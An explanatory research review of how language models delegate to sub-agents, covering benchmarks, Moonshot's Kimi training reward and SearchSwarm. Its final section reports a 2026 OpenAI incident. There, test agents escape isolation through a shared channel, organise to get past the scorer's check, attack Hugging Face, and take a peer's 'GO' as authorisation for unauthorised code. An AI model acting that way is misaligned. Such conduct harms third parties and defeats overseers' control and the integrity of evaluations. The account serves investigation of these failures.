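Gao and colleagues used fixed rules to label the main skill the orchestrator had been using before each call, such as numerical computation or retrieving information. They then checked whether it had picked the peer with the best record on that skill in the set-aside tasks. When the orchestrator was given only the peers' names, it picked the best peer in 14.2 per cent of the scored calls. Picking at random from ten peers would give 10 per cent, so the models either had little knowledge of one another's strengths or made little use of it. When the orchestrator could request profiles of its peers, the figure was 29.5 per cent.

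The share of well-directed calls doubled, but their number fell, from about 48 out of 339 with names only to about 36 out of 122 with profiles on demand. Calls to lower-ranked peers fell much further, from about 291 to 86. The models may have become better at choosing a helper, or they may have stopped making calls they would have directed badly.

Both percentages also leave out many calls. The delegation rates imply over 900 calls in the names-only condition and nearly 400 with profiles on demand, about three times as many as the researchers scored. Calls at the very start of a task may have been left out because there was no earlier work to label. A few models account for many of the scored calls. For Gemini 3 Flash on GAIA, the share of best choices rose from 11 to 33 per cent, which alone could have had a large effect on the average.

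The label is also only a rough guide to the subtask, because it describes what the orchestrator had been doing, and an orchestrator often asks for help with something else. In the four conditions with profiles, 688 of the 832 scored calls received the same label, for calling tools in the correct format, which is the default when a tool fits no more specific category. In most cases, the "best" peer was therefore the one with the best record on tasks with that label, regardless of what the orchestrator wanted from it.

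Gemini 3 Flash, the two DeepSeek models and GPT-5.5 chose peers from their own developer 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. Each had one such peer among ten, so random choice would pick it 10 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5 had the highest ratio, choosing GPT-5.4 in about 19 of its 52 calls, where chance would predict five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose its sibling about two more times than chance would predict. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its sibling less often than chance would predict.

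The chance rate assumes that all peers are equally good. GPT-5.4 was one of the stronger models available, so GPT-5.5 may have had good reason to choose it. A model may also have read more about its own family, or have trained with its developer's other models as helpers. Any of these would produce the same ratio.

### Flat scores and a high ceiling

Average task scores barely changed between conditions. On GAIA they stayed between 39.3 and 40.8 per cent, and in a statistical model of all 23,375 runs, no other condition differed reliably on average from the names-only condition. This is to be expected, since even a perfect choice of helper can't raise the average much when models delegate so rarely.

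Individual models' scores changed more. On GAIA, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.6 to 57.1 per cent when profiles were available on demand, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost between 4.5 and 6.8 points in every condition with profiles. Gao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of these differences may be noise.

They also estimated how much better the models could have done. For each task in the names-only condition, they identified the main skill and assumed that the orchestrator handed the whole task to the peer with the best record on that skill, and that this peer succeeded as often as it had on the set-aside tasks. Under these assumptions, the average would rise from 40.7 to 67.5 per cent on GAIA, from 69.5 to 84.8 on tau-bench and from 53.6 to 84.9 on BFCL.

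The researchers call this estimate optimistic. It assumes that the orchestrator always recognises the skill, that the helper does just as well without having seen the earlier work, and that explaining the task and using the answer add no overhead. If helpers reached only 70 per cent of their earlier success rate, the gaps would shrink to about 15 points on GAIA, 6 on tau-bench and 19 on BFCL.

Choosing the best of ten records also inflates the estimate, because the top score is partly luck when each record covers few tasks. If ten models all had a true success rate of 75 per cent and each attempted 22 tasks, the number behind one figure in Claude Opus 4.7's profile, the best would appear to succeed about 88 per cent of the time, although choosing it would bring no improvement.

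The weakest models have the largest gaps. On GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 scored 17 per cent and could supposedly have reached 80 by delegating, while Gemini 3.1 Pro already scored 93 and had almost nothing to gain. Much of the ceiling therefore measures the effect of a weak model giving its entire task to a strong one, and a user could get the same benefit by choosing the strong model. Dividing a task among several specialists might sometimes achieve more, but the estimate doesn't cover that.

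DecisionBench also didn't test the models without the delegation tool. It can't show whether the helpers improved results at all, or whether a model that delegated in two tasks out of ten would have done better delegating in none or in five. Gao and colleagues call the behaviour "emergent" because no programmer assigned the roles and no separately trained program directed the calls. Those reasons concern the scaffold rather than the models' training. The developers of these models disclose little about their post-training, and Moonshot, which made one of them, had trained an earlier model specifically to run sub-agents, so most of these results can't be placed on the training scale.

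### Helpers for very long inputs

An experiment with a much stronger hint produced far more delegation. Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and they tend to get worse well before they reach the limit. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let models work on inputs of up to about 11 million tokens by keeping the text outside the model:

1. The scaffold stores the input in a Python programming session and gives the model only some facts about it, such as its length.
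2. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, search it or split it up. The scaffold runs the code and returns a shortened version of whatever it prints.
3. The code can also send a piece of the text, with a question, to another language model. It can do this inside a loop, for instance once for every chapter of a book.
4. The model continues until it marks an answer as final.

Qwen3-Coder, a large open model from Alibaba, called copies of itself, as the name suggests, but GPT-5 sent its questions to GPT-5-mini, which is smaller and cheaper. In the main setting, the helpers could not call helpers of their own.

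Zhang and colleagues had not trained either model for this scaffold, but their prompt came close to instructing the models to delegate. Models were "strongly encouraged to use as much as possible" the option of querying others, and the prompt contained several worked examples of splitting a text and asking a question about each part. Varying the examples considerably changed both the models' first attempt at dividing the task and their final scores. Even examples unrelated to the task helped.

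The models still had to decide how to apply the method. In one case, GPT-5 was given 1,000 documents and asked who had won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew. It searched for words from the question and for its own guesses, such as "dinengdeng", a Filipino stew. This turned up a promising article, which it gave to a helper to read. After the helper found a name, GPT-5 made two more calls to confirm the details and shorten the name to the requested form. The prompt had recommended dividing the text into chunks and asking about each, but GPT-5 skipped nearly all of the text and used helpers only where reading was necessary.

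Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen3-Coder made hundreds to thousands of helper calls for a simple task, compared with about ten for GPT-5. For example, to answer one question about a list of 3,182 short trivia questions, it wrote a function that asked a helper to classify one line at a time. In another task, it built an answer from its helpers' replies, repeated the whole process five times, and then returned an answer that was different from the first and wrong.

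These counts can't be compared directly with those from DecisionBench, where the model had to write out every request. Here, one line of code can produce a thousand calls, so the number of calls reflects a single decision about how finely to divide the work. Many of the calls are also borderline cases of delegation, because a helper that must reply with one of six category names has little more latitude than a text search. A helper has much more latitude when it reads an article and works out who won a contest.

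Unlike DecisionBench, this experiment included a version with no helpers, in which the models could still examine the text with code:

| Model | Task | Model alone (%) | With code, no helpers (%) | With code and helpers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Questions about software code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5 | Research in 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| GPT-5 | Classifying and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
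| GPT-5 | Finding all matching pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Questions about software code | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Research in 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Classifying and counting entries | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Finding all matching pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

On the first two tasks, most of the improvement came from code, partly because many of the inputs were too long for the models to read directly. Helpers mattered more on the last two, where the model has to understand nearly every entry and keyword searches work poorly. Having helpers available lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on questions about software by ten points. So on some tasks, a model that always delegated would have done worse than one that never did.

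### Too many calls and too few

Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls, and Anthropic has similarly warned that Claude Opus 4.6 starts sub-agents too readily. Both problems were addressed by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues warned Qwen3-Coder in its prompt that calls were expensive and told it to combine as much material as possible in each.

Over-use could come from training. If the reward depends only on the final answer and ignores how much compute a model uses, it doesn't penalise pointless calls that leave the answer right. Training would then favour more calls if they occasionally correct a failing attempt and rarely make a good one fail. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether this happened with Opus 4.6. Qwen3-Coder's over-use may also have come from the prompt, which the researchers originally wrote for GPT-5. Qwen3-Coder may have interpreted its encouragement to make calls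 more literally than GPT-5 did.

GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem on LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made up of smaller ones that depend on each other. The model solved 26 per cent of the mathematics problems by itself but only 5.6 per cent in the recursive scaffold. Zhang and colleagues then gave it detailed directions to break each problem into parts, give every part to a helper and do no mathematics itself, and its score rose to 32 per cent. Over all five subjects, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7 per cent alone, 50.6 per cent in the scaffold and 65.6 per cent when the directions were added.

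One warning sign listed in the directions was that the model had taken more than two turns but made fewer than three rounds of calls, which meant that it was solving the problem itself. This suggests that the researchers had seen GPT-5.2 do that. The model could delegate well once someone described the procedure, but having the tool wasn't enough to make it delegate on the mathematics problems. Base models showed a similar gap between what they could do and what they tended to do, both in step-by-step reasoning and in reflection.

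Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 successful runs by Qwen3-Coder, a much larger model. Its scores in the scaffold improved by a median of 28 per cent on four tasks unrelated to the training material, and it made fewer mistakes and cost much less to run. A commercial model's post-training could easily include that many records of delegation without the developer mentioning them.

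### When the orchestrator has no choice

A low rate of delegation might also mean that a model is bad at delegating and is right to avoid it. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability separately by making delegation compulsory. The orchestrator could not use the task's tools or answer by itself, and the scaffold hid part of the task's material from it. It had to divide up the work, create sub-agents, pick a model for each from a fixed set of mostly small ones, and combine their results. The benchmark has 400 problems of eight kinds, including downloading the right files from a confusing website, finding the cause of a software failure and writing a long survey article.

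GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator on six of the eight kinds of problem, averaging 50.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came second with 43.5, and the weakest of the ten orchestrators, a small Qwen model, scored 25.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model tested both ways, averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 working alone. As an orchestrator it could also call on other developers' models, so the difference isn't all due to dividing the work.

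A language model graded how well each orchestrator split the task, assigned the pieces and combined the answers, and it usually gave the lowest marks for combining the answers. This may help explain why choosing better helpers made so little difference in DecisionBench, since an orchestrator can pick the right helper and still misuse its answer.

Notes on earlier runs also helped the orchestrators. Gao, Jin and colleagues had a language model summarise GPT-5.4's runs as general workflows, practical tips and assessments of each helper model, then added these notes to the prompt. GPT-5.4's score rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on finding the causes of software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on long articles. The assessments of the helpers contributed most. When the researchers gave the same notes to four other models, scores improved in 14 of 16 comparisons. The models therefore lacked some information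 about their helpers, which a prompt can supply without further training.

Running more sub-agents at once did not reliably save time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 ran the most in parallel, but Gemini 3 Flash ran a moderate number and gained the most speed from them. Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8 on the tasks, well below GPT-5.4. A strong tendency to start sub-agents is separate from the ability to organise them well, and different models showed these traits in the tests.

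## Systems deliberately trained to delegate

Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model in SwarmBench, possibly because its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rewarded it for starting them. Moonshot released the model in January 2026 and described this training in a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). The report shows what Moonshot thought it had to add before a model would delegate reliably.

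### How Moonshot trained the orchestrator

Moonshot calls its method parallel-agent reinforcement learning. One attempt at a task goes like this:

1. The orchestrator receives a task and the usual tools for searching the web, reading pages and running code. It also has a tool that creates a sub-agent, with a name and instructions that the orchestrator writes, and another that sends a sub-agent a task.
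2. The sub-agents work at the same time, each with its own context. Each returns a result to the orchestrator.
3. The orchestrator reads the results, creates more sub-agents or uses its own tools if it needs to, and answers.
4. The training program scores the attempt and updates the orchestrator only. The sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, which training never changes.

Creating a sub-agent is therefore an action like any other, and reinforcement can make it more or less common. Moonshot's researchers kept the sub-agents fixed because a score for the whole attempt is weak evidence of how well any one of them performed. The final answer can be right even if a sub-agent made a mistake, or wrong even if some sub-agents did their work correctly. If only the orchestrator learns, the score applies to how it divided the work and used the sub-agents' results.

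The reward has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}(x,y) = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the task and $y$ the solution. The last term, $r_{\text{perf}}$, is the outcome reward, which scores the solution. The first, $r_{\text{parallel}}$, rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. Moonshot added it to prevent what it calls "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator ends up doing all the work itself. But a model can get this reward by starting many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the orchestrator for subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

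The technical report describes serial collapse as a local optimum, meaning a habit that is better than any small change to it but worse than some more distant alternative. An invented example shows how that could happen and why a temporary reward might help:

| Stage of training | Average reward, working alone | Result when delegating | Extra reward | Total when delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
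| Early | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Late | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

Early in training, the orchestrator writes poor instructions and misuses the replies, so delegating lowers its chance of success. With the outcome reward alone, it would learn to delegate less before it had enough practice to benefit. The extra reward keeps it practising, and by the time that reward is gone, delegating raises its chance of success.

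### A time limit that favours parallel work

Moonshot also limited how long an attempt could take, and it counted time in a way that favours parallel work. The measure, critical steps, adds up the orchestrator's own steps and, for each group of sub-agents running together, the steps of the slowest one:

$$C = \sum_{t} \left(m_t + \max_i s_{i,t}\right)$$

In this formula, $C$ is the number of critical steps, $t$ numbers the stages of the attempt, $m_t$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$ (usually one), and $s_{i,t}$ is the number sub-agent $i$ takes in that stage. Suppose a task requires reading ten documents, each of which takes eight steps. An orchestrator working alone needs 80 critical steps. If it uses one step to start ten sub-agents, one per document, the total is nine. If it instead gives six documents to one sub-agent and one each to four others, the total is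 49, because the stage lasts until the slowest sub-agent finishes. With a limit of 40 critical steps, only the even division would succeed.

The researchers then built training tasks that were hard to finish one step at a time within the limits, such as searching many independent sources or downloading large numbers of files. The prompts did not tell the model to work in parallel, so on the prompt scale, delegation during training was offered rather than instructed. But the tasks, the time limit and the extra reward all favoured delegation, so K2.5 is the clearest case so far of behaviour that a developer rewarded directly.

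Moonshot AI writes in its launch post, *Kimi K2.5*, that it added the time limit to "further force parallel strategies to emerge". A strategy that developers force is not emergent if "emergent" means that nobody designed it in. In a looser sense, the term better fits one part of the behaviour, because Moonshot supplied no list of roles and the orchestrator made up its own specialists for each task, such as a physics researcher or a fact checker.

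### What the published results show

The report compares K2.5 working alone with K2.5 using sub-agents on three tests. BrowseComp tests how well a system finds hard-to-find facts on the web, WideSearch tests how well it gathers large collections of facts, and the third test is Moonshot's own.

| Test | Alone (%) | Alone, clearing its context when full (%) | With sub-agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
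| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | not reported | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test | 41.6 | not reported | 58.3 |

Most of the improvement on BrowseComp may not come from dividing the work. The model gained 14.3 of the 17.8 points when it worked alone but could discard its history and carry on. The largest gain without such an alternative explanation is on Moonshot's own test, which the company designed to reward parallel work. On WideSearch, sub-agents also cut the time needed to reach a given score by a factor of 3 to 4.5.

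All these figures come from the same trained model, so they measure the benefit of having sub-agents, not of training a model to use them. Moonshot published no comparison with an orchestrator trained without the extra reward. Its plots show parallel work and accuracy rising gradually during training. If parallel work kept rising as the extra reward was phased out, the outcome reward and the time limit were enough to sustain delegation once the model had learned it. The report doesn't give the schedule for reducing the extra reward, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

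In one demonstration in the report, K2.5 delegated work because of a standing instruction, although the user's request did not mention sub-agents. The user gave the model 32 video files, about 24 hours of someone playing a computer game, and asked for a web page with a timeline. The model created one sub-agent for each video and later nine more to cut clips. In its reasoning, it cited a file of standing instructions, according to which "for large videos (≥25MB), I should use subagents in parallel". The model itself worked out what each sub-agent should look for and where to save the result.

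Moonshot AI reports that K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents, which together can take up to 1,500 steps. *Kimi K2.6*, the company's post announcing the successor it released in April 2026, gives maximums of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 total steps. If a run reached both maximums, each sub-agent would average 15 steps in K2.5 and about 13 in K2.6, so the newer system allows more sub-agents without giving each one more steps. The company's product page, Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, gives a speed advantage over a single agent of about 4.5 times, the same as the best figure for K2.5.

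In SwarmBench, Gao and colleagues found that Moonshot's K2.5 gained no more speed from parallel work than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer sub-agents at once. A large Qwen model also ran far more sub-agents in parallel than most of the other models. A high rate of parallel work is therefore not unique to models trained with Moonshot's method, unless Qwen's developers used something similar.

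### SearchSwarm: learning from examples of delegation

A developer can also teach delegation by demonstration. In *SearchSwarm*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) started from Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model with 30 billion parameters that its developers had already trained to research questions on the web. They wanted it to hand searches to sub-agents, which are fresh copies of the same model. They prefer to see this as one model managing its own context, but it counts as delegation in the sense used here because the copy decides how to do the search and the main agent relies on its report.

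They first wrote a scaffold that gets a model to delegate well. They instructed the main agent to delegate searches that take many steps and to do short ones itself. When it delegates, it has to explain the subtask as it would to a new colleague, including why the question matters, what is already known and which leads have failed. The sub-agents have to cite a source for every important finding so that the main agent can check it. The main agent still decides which explanation to pursue and when to stop.

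Lan and colleagues then made the training examples in three stages:

1. They ran models in this scaffold on questions from two public collections and recorded everything the models wrote and every tool they called. In some runs one model played both parts. In others a stronger model directed a weaker one, because unreliable helpers forced the main agent to divide the work more carefully and check it more strictly.
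2. They kept the main agent's record only if the final answer was right, and a sub-agent's record only if it came from such a run. They also removed runs with faults such as invented citations or the same search repeated over and over.
3. They fine-tuned Tongyi DeepResearch to reproduce what the models had written, but not the search results and web pages that the models had received.

The trained model scored 68.1 per cent on BrowseComp, up from 43.4 for the original model, and 82.5 per cent on GAIA, up from 70.9. Calls to sub-agents made up more than 70 per cent of the main agent's tool calls on BrowseComp and at least 43 per cent on GAIA.

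Given the same scaffold, with its instructions to delegate, the original model never called a sub-agent. Lan and colleagues conclude that delegation does not emerge from the scaffold alone and requires explicit training. That is true of Tongyi DeepResearch, but their results with another model count against the general claim. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, which is more than 20 times larger, on 200 BrowseComp questions. It scored 47.7 per cent without a delegation tool, 50.0 with the tool and a bare description of its inputs, and 57.7 with the full scaffold, which also made it call sub-agents much more often. DeepSeek V3.2 had none of the SearchSwarm training, though its developer may have trained it on something similar.

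Tongyi DeepResearch may have ignored the tool because its earlier training had prepared it to do its own searching. A model that has trained for a long time with one set of tools may almost never try a new one. Outcome reward can't strengthen a strategy the model never tries, but even a modest number of demonstrations would lead the model to use the tool sometimes, and reward could then strengthen that use.

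The trained model kept about a third of its improvement when Lan and colleagues removed the sub-agent tool, scoring 52.0 per cent on the 200 questions, compared with 43.5 for the original model. The examples evidently taught the model to research questions more methodically, with or without sub-agents.

Lan and colleagues also argue that ordinary text contains few examples of this skill. People write a lot about managers and teams, and they often describe who did what on a project. But they rarely record the moment when someone halfway through a search decided to pass part of it on, together with the full briefing and the reply. Pretraining may therefore teach a model what delegating is but much less about how to do it.

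### What serial collapse implies about outcome reward

The Kimi case suggests that models don't readily learn to delegate just from being rewarded for good results. If they did, Moonshot AI would not have needed an extra reward for delegation. Moonshot AI calls serial collapse a common failure, in which the orchestrator works serially even though it can work in parallel. DecisionBench's low delegation rates seem to fit the same pattern.

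The argument is weak in that form, first because delegation uses extra tokens and rarely helps enough on short tasks to justify them. An orchestrator trained on many short tasks should therefore learn to work alone, which would be good judgement rather than a failure to discover delegation. Moonshot itself writes that parallel work is not always an advantage and that the model has to learn when to use it. Moonshot also started training with small models as sub-agents and later replaced them with larger ones, so the orchestrator would have had good reason to delegate less at the start.

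A time limit might also have been enough to produce delegation without a reward for each sub-agent. In the ten-document example, a limit of 40 steps makes working alone fail every time, so an ordinary outcome reward would favour any attempt that happened to divide the work well. Moonshot used both measures and reports no run with only one of them. It may have added the extra reward to save money, because training attempts with dozens of sub-agents are expensive and rewarding a model for trying delegation avoids waiting for it to do so by chance.

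One model's reluctance to delegate is weak evidence that a later or larger model will be reluctant too, as the contrast between Tongyi DeepResearch and DeepSeek V3.2 suggests. A more capable orchestrator writes better instructions from the start and delegates to more capable copies of itself, so its early attempts are more likely to succeed. In the invented example above, the early result might be 0.50 instead of 0.30, and no extra reward would be needed.

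At least one experienced developer found that outcome reward tended to push an orchestrator towards working alone, in a setting where delegation would eventually have helped. The evidence is the developer's description, with no published measurements of how often this happened. It suggests that we shouldn't assume models will delegate wherever it would be useful, but it gives little reason to expect that stronger models under time pressure won't delegate.

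### What developers disclose

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) covers 84 papers, benchmarks and industrial systems up to 4 May 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was the only industrial system among them whose developer explicitly disclosed using reinforcement learning to train the orchestrator.

| System | What the developer has published | What this reveals about training to delegate |
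|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | A technical report with the reward and the method | Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator for creating sub-agents |
| Kimi K2.6 | Product pages with the number of sub-agents and steps | Too little to establish how Moonshot trained it |
| OpenAI's Codex | Descriptions of programming agents working in parallel | Nothing about whether coordination was a training target |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Documentation of sub-agents, and an account of 16 Claudes building a compiler | Nothing about whether coordination was a training target |

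Zhang notes that even for K2.5, the public details are not enough to repeat the training. The survey is one person's selection, so other developers may have disclosed such training elsewhere or since. It does show that the methods are widely available. Zhang's collection includes 42 reinforcement learning methods, some of which train an orchestrator to decide when to start a sub-agent or which agent to give a task. None explicitly trains it to decide when to stop, which may be relevant to models that start too many sub-agents.

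When K2.5 delegates work without being asked, it is doing something it was trained to do. When Claude or a GPT model does the same, outsiders can't tell whether it was trained to, because the developers haven't said. Both companies have an obvious reason to train for delegation, since they sell products in which agents work in parallel, but their silence doesn't show that they did.

A developer's statement that it never rewarded delegation would not show that the behavior was untrained either. The statement could be true even if the developer gave the model sub-agent tools while rewarding it for finishing long tasks on time. The developer might also have fine-tuned the model on successful runs, some of which contained delegation, as Lan and colleagues did on purpose. Calling a model's delegation untrained therefore requires knowing which tools it had during reward training, what limits applied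 and what its fine-tuning examples contained. A model with that history could still surprise its developers by delegating in a new way, for example through a channel meant for something else. The method would be new, but the tendency to delegate could have come from training.

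## The OpenAI agents that organised a workforce in July 2026

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a shared channel, and some went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to cooperate or given them a tool for delegating work. Over the next few days, one agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others.

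The most detailed account of how the agents organised comes from outside OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents wrote to one another between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI with a copy of the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis and could remove confidential details from what they published.

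About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

### An impossible task and a request for help

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs the flaw cannot be used in that way, which makes those tasks unintentionally impossible.

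OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in the shared channel, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may be solvable but very hard.

On 8 July, one agent concluded that its flaw could never reveal the flag. It had noticed other agents running at the same time and reasoned that they might have the same or a related task, so it left a short message describing the problem and asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and the channel had become what the investigators call a message board.

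The first message was a request for help but not yet delegation, since it set no subtask and named no recipient. Other agents in the same test had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier, which the agent that asked for ideas did not know about. Two separate starts within a day suggest that the idea was more than an accident of one run.

But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a rare idea was likely to occur to at least one of them. If there were 20,000 agents, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of leaving a message for the others, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 98 per cent. After that, other agents only had to find the message and answer it. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a single agent with an impossible task would look for help.

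The number of agents that joined is more informative, but it also has to be compared with the number launched. About 1,200 agents used the main board, which is 6 per cent if OpenAI launched 20,000 and less if it launched more. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part if it had allowed them more reasoning, so the overall percentage hides large differences between agents with small and large reasoning budgets.

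### How much of the traffic was delegation

In under a week, the 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues sorted the traffic by the standard openings that agents used for different kinds of message:

| Kind of message | Number, 7–13 July | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 50 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26 |
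| Results | 6,716 | 9 |
| Files | 5,161 | 7 |
| Coordination, such as assignments, plans and holds | 3,810 | 5 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4 |

Half the messages only shared information or ideas. Any delegation is mostly in the coordination messages and requests, which together make up less than a third of the total. In many of the requests, an agent only asked another what it knew. These proportions exclude entries that the investigators could not classify, most of which they believe are fragments of files.

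Delegation also explains only part of how agents came to join the attack. The investigators had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to its labels, 97 expressed an interest in how the test was scored, but only 25 mentioned an assignment or an agreed division of labour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully. If the labels are roughly right, most of these agents read what others were doing and decided to do it too. Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent joined.

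### The agent that handed out work

On the morning of 9 July, about ten hours after the main board began, an agent with the same impossible task as the board's founder but a much larger budget arrived and asked for the founder's notes. The founder reasoned that the new agent could take over its research, and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects.

The investigators call the newcomer PHASEONE[big], where the bracketed word replaces a part of its name that OpenAI withheld. It wrote in its reasoning that there were too many duplicate efforts and that it should "not own everything". The published version of that sentence also mentions building "a way to delegate", but those words are in brackets too, so they may be a paraphrase. The clearer evidence of delegation is that it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents.

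By then the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags for their tasks, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Most of the assignments were about ways to get past this second check.

In one early assignment, the sender named the recipient, suggested an area for it to investigate, listed areas that other agents already had, and told it where to send a report. That counts as delegation, since the recipient could choose how to do the work. The sender also seems to have acted on what other agents reported. During the attack, it asked some agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the test. They found none, and it apparently abandoned the attack, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of budget.

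Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share was closer to 20 per cent on 9 July and had fallen to about 5 per cent by 11 July, when other coordinators became more active. The researchers warn that these figures combine two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment. Even on the highest estimate, other agents sent about four-fifths of the assignments, so this agent was a prominent coordinator but did not manage the whole board.

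Recipients often delegated work to other agents in turn. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent. The figure counts agents that received an assignment, whether or not they completed it.

One project shows how a chain of delegation could work. An agent had suggested that others gather information about the scorer as they submitted their answers. A submitting agent's run was about to end, so it could not use the information itself, but it could arrange for the information to reach the board. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried this on 9 July, and then interest faded. PHASEONE[big] revived the project by assigning a series of agents to lead it and telling them to recruit volunteers. Many attempts on 10 July failed.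 Early the next day, the leaders recruited an agent that received suggestions and files from a dozen or more others, and its attempt revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

PHASEONE[big] chose a project that others had dropped and found agents to continue it, which is much of what a human manager does. It didn't come up with the idea, carry out the successful attempt or do most of the technical work.

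### Recruiters, holds and vetoes

Some experiments could ruin the run of any agent that tried them. PHASEONE[big] often assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter, to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take the risk. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its score was already lost while the information could help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent's reasoning suggests it gave in, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

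This kind of bargaining is strong evidence that the agents were delegating and not just calling one another like tools, because a recipient could refuse, delay or ask for reasons. The agent that first proposed collecting information about the scorer prepared its own attempt but abandoned it minutes before submitting, because it judged that the likely benefit did not justify the risk to its task.

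Agents also needed rules for the things they shared. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, STOP to halt work, and "owner" for the agent in charge of something. In one team, only the owner was supposed to replace one shared file. When the file disappeared and the owner did not respond, a teammate looked for a precedent, announced a countdown and waited for objections before putting back its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

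The rules often worked less well. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another called a hold but found that something in a shared project had changed anyway. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began cryptographically signing important messages so that others could check who had sent them. Nineteen agents published keys, and they signed 429 messages that day. At least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

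An agent could also set aside its own judgement because of a message from another agent. OpenAI describes an agent that recognised it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

The same rules could restrain agents. One agent proposed writing to the owner of a private data set to request access, and asked the board to consent or veto. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped it. A few agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and declined to join.

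### How much the coordination achieved

Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Their best evidence comes from experiments that no agent could do alone. An agent can't learn from what happens after it submits its answer, but other agents can.

The investigators are much less sure that the coordination helped overall. The agents never found a general way past the check they were worried about, and the investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination served that goal and how much distracted from it. Other agents might have made some of the discoveries alone at about the same time. The investigators did not test the same agents without a board.

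The check did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test. The agents had read about it in the published description of ExploitGym and assumed that OpenAI used it. OpenAI writes that all this work did not improve the agents' scores. Sharing information may have made the mistake worse, because the founder passed this assumption to PHASEONE[big] in its notes, and PHASEONE[big] then organised much of its work around it.

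Assigning work did not guarantee progress either. The software containers the agents worked in sometimes crashed and restarted. Several agents claimed to have found patterns in the restarts, but later restarts contradicted them. PHASEONE[big] assigned one agent to investigate, but that agent made little progress. Another agent later built a working monitoring system.

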